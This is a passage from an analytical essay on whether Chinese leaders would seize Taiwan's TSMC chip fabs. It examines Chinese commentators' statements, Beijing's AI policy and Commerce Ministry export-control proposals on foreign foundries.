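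She was also worried about time. She said TSMC was moving to the United States and would build six plants there. The company had announced only one at the time, though its plans have since grown well beyond six. In the Taipei Times translation, she says China must not let "all the goals" of this transfer succeed, while in Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar* she says it "absolutely" cannot let the goal be achieved. Only the first version leaves room for some plants in America. Chinascope also uses the milder "get hold of TSMC" instead of "seize".

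The remark looks less like a war plan in the longer translation, because she was discussing how China should prepare for American containment and TSMC was one item among several. She also wanted China to support Russia openly, work more closely with Europe and delay foreign efforts to cut its supply chains. She did not explain how China would keep the fabs running under the sanctions that had provoked it to take them.

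McKinney offers Chen as evidence that influential people in China think about TSMC in terms of costs and benefits. His second example is the columnist Chen Feng, who called Taiwan's chip industry a possible "springboard" for China's economic transformation. But the title of Chen Feng's article means "The dawn of Taiwan's peaceful unification is in fact quietly rising". He evidently hoped China would gain the industry without a war, which is a reason to want working fabs but not to invade. McKinney acknowledges that the two examples may not be decisive. He also quotes Trump's claim that the chip plants are the "apple of President Xi's eye", but that is an American's guess about Xi rather than Chinese evidence.

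### Hupan Kanju's plan for TSMC after unification

In August 2026 Hupan Kanju (湖畔看局), a Beijing-linked social media account that comments on Taiwan, took up the question of what should happen to TSMC after unification. A Taiwanese news report of August 28 presents the article as an answer to American talk of destroying the fabs. The account proposed three guarantees:

1. TSMC would keep control of its own management and technology, with clear protection for property.
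2. It would gain access to the huge Chinese market and work closely with Chinese manufacturers.
3. Smaller suppliers and service companies would grow along with it, so that ordinary families shared the benefits.

The account described TSMC as both an economic lifeline and a pillar of Taiwan's security, and argued that the company's fate would help show how well Beijing governed the island. It described a kind of silicon shield under Chinese rule, writing that real security would come from merging the two sides' supply chains deeply enough to make them irreplaceable to each other.

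The plan assigns *K* a high value but offers no support for capturing the fabs by force. It depends on undamaged factories, willing engineers and foreign customers who still want to buy, all of which Beijing would probably lose in a war. The first guarantee seems aimed at engineers and managers who might otherwise leave. If the account reflects official thinking, Beijing understands that it needs their cooperation. But outsiders can't tell whether an official approved the article, and Beijing wouldn't have to keep a promise of good treatment until after unification. It also promised Hong Kong autonomy, and many people in Taiwan think it broke that promise.

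Chen Wenling and the account Hupan Kanju both want China to have TSMC, but Chen focuses on keeping it from the Americans, while the account describes it as a reward for peaceful unification. The Taiwan Affairs Office seems closer to the account's view. When a reporter asked about joining China's robotics supply chains at its April 1, 2026 press conference, the office said that people in Taiwan strongly support integration with the mainland.

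### What Chinese leaders expect from AI

The cut-off argument works only if Chinese leaders believe AI could give the United States a decisive lead. The public record supports only the weaker claim that they regard AI as strategically important and want to spread it through the economy. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called AI a strategic technology that brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He stressed practical applications and told officials to concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and other AI products by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

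These plans suggest that China's leaders aren't waiting for a single breakthrough, but they may still believe one will come. A government can put AI into factories and still fear that a rival will build something much stronger. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that the secrecy of Chinese politics makes the leaders' views on AGI hard to judge. They also note that Chinese researchers are trying approaches other than large language models, such as systems modeled on the brain. Defense One reports that state-run media increasingly share the forecast of AGI by 2029, but editors may be choosing it because it is exciting, not because it reflects the Politburo's views.

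In more recent documents, officials treat AI as a present danger. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including a ban on exporting AI that writes and mutates malicious code. Its spokesperson warned of attacks on infrastructure and the defense industry and said AI must always remain under human control. These concerns about misuse and loss of control differ from a fear that the United States will win an AI race.

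A month later Washington announced its rule on remote access to what it called "American super intelligence technology". Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "economic coercion" and of suppressing China's high-tech industries, and promised "necessary measures". He did not mention Taiwan or use the word "superintelligence". A routine briefing is an unlikely place to threaten war, but Guo could have described the controls as a threat to China's survival, and he instead described them as a trade dispute.

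Neither Powers-Riggs and Bresnick nor Defense One cites a Chinese text that links the AI race to the timing of action against Taiwan. They infer the link from what Chinese leaders might come to believe. Such a text may exist, since the People's Liberation Army keeps its most serious planning secret and much Chinese military writing never reaches foreign readers. But for now, the idea that *D* is large in Beijing's calculations comes from Americans.

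China's emphasis on applications could also change how its leaders see a chip cut-off. If they think AI matters mostly because millions of businesses use it, they would expect a cut-off to gradually weaken the American economy rather than stop a breakthrough. It would weaken China's economy in the same way, because adoption on the scale China has planned also takes an enormous number of chips.

### The proposal on foreign foundries

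On July 21, 2026, the Financial Times reported that China's Commerce Ministry was asking companies about rules to keep overseas chipmakers from producing advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. Reuters' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026) names TSMC and Qualcomm among those chipmakers. Qualcomm owns no fabs, so the proposal may have been broader than a ban on foreign foundries, or just vague. The ministry had not decided anything. In Taiwan, SETN interpreted the proposal as a way to steer orders to SMIC and quoted an expert who expected it to backfire on China. In her September article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Hsiao treated the proposal as evidence that Xi does not want Taiwan for its fabs.

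The draft that followed on October 16 took nearly the opposite approach. The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, banning the export of 14 and restricting the other 26. The controls would cover chip design as well as AI models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). But the Commerce Ministry said that Chinese companies sending AI-related technology abroad to have chips made there would get automatic licenses, in most cases as soon as they applied. The draft would therefore let Chinese companies keep using TSMC, though the final list may differ because the public could comment until November 15.

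This removes the main recent evidence for Hsiao's conclusion, although her other reason, that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before Taiwan had chips, still holds. The proposal was not strong evidence about the capture motive, because a government that planned to invade would also want its companies to stop relying on Taiwan's fabs, which would shut down when the fighting began. By the same reasoning, the October draft is a slight sign that Beijing does not expect a war soon, but the simpler explanation is that SMIC can't yet make all the chips Chinese companies want. The ministry said it had consulted the main companies before it published the draft.

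The draft more clearly affects China's losses in a war. A ban would have pushed China toward low dependence, which reduced Taiwan's protection by about six points in the earlier example. Automatic licenses slow that shift, because designers such as Xiaomi can keep ordering their best phone chips from TSMC. They make little difference to AI accelerators, because American restrictions already keep TSMC from making advanced ones for Chinese customers.

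China's spending, however, suggests that its leaders are not counting on TSMC's fabs to solve their chip shortage. In May 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. If the money produces working fabs, *L*<sub>chips</sub> will fall whatever the licensing rules are. The spending is weak evidence about Beijing's plans for Taiwan, since American export controls are reason enough for it. Chinese leaders do seem to want TSMC's staff. In April 2026 Taiwan's National Security Bureau said that China was luring away the island's chip engineers. The bureau has an interest in raising the alarm, but its claim is consistent with the large signing bonuses that Beijing has offered for years.

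The new rules would also give the Commerce Ministry a new power, because it could start refusing the automatic licenses. If it did so while SMIC was still unable to make the same chips, Beijing would be accepting a loss in peacetime to lose less later. Such refusals would be better evidence of Beijing's intentions than anything its spokespeople have said about TSMC.
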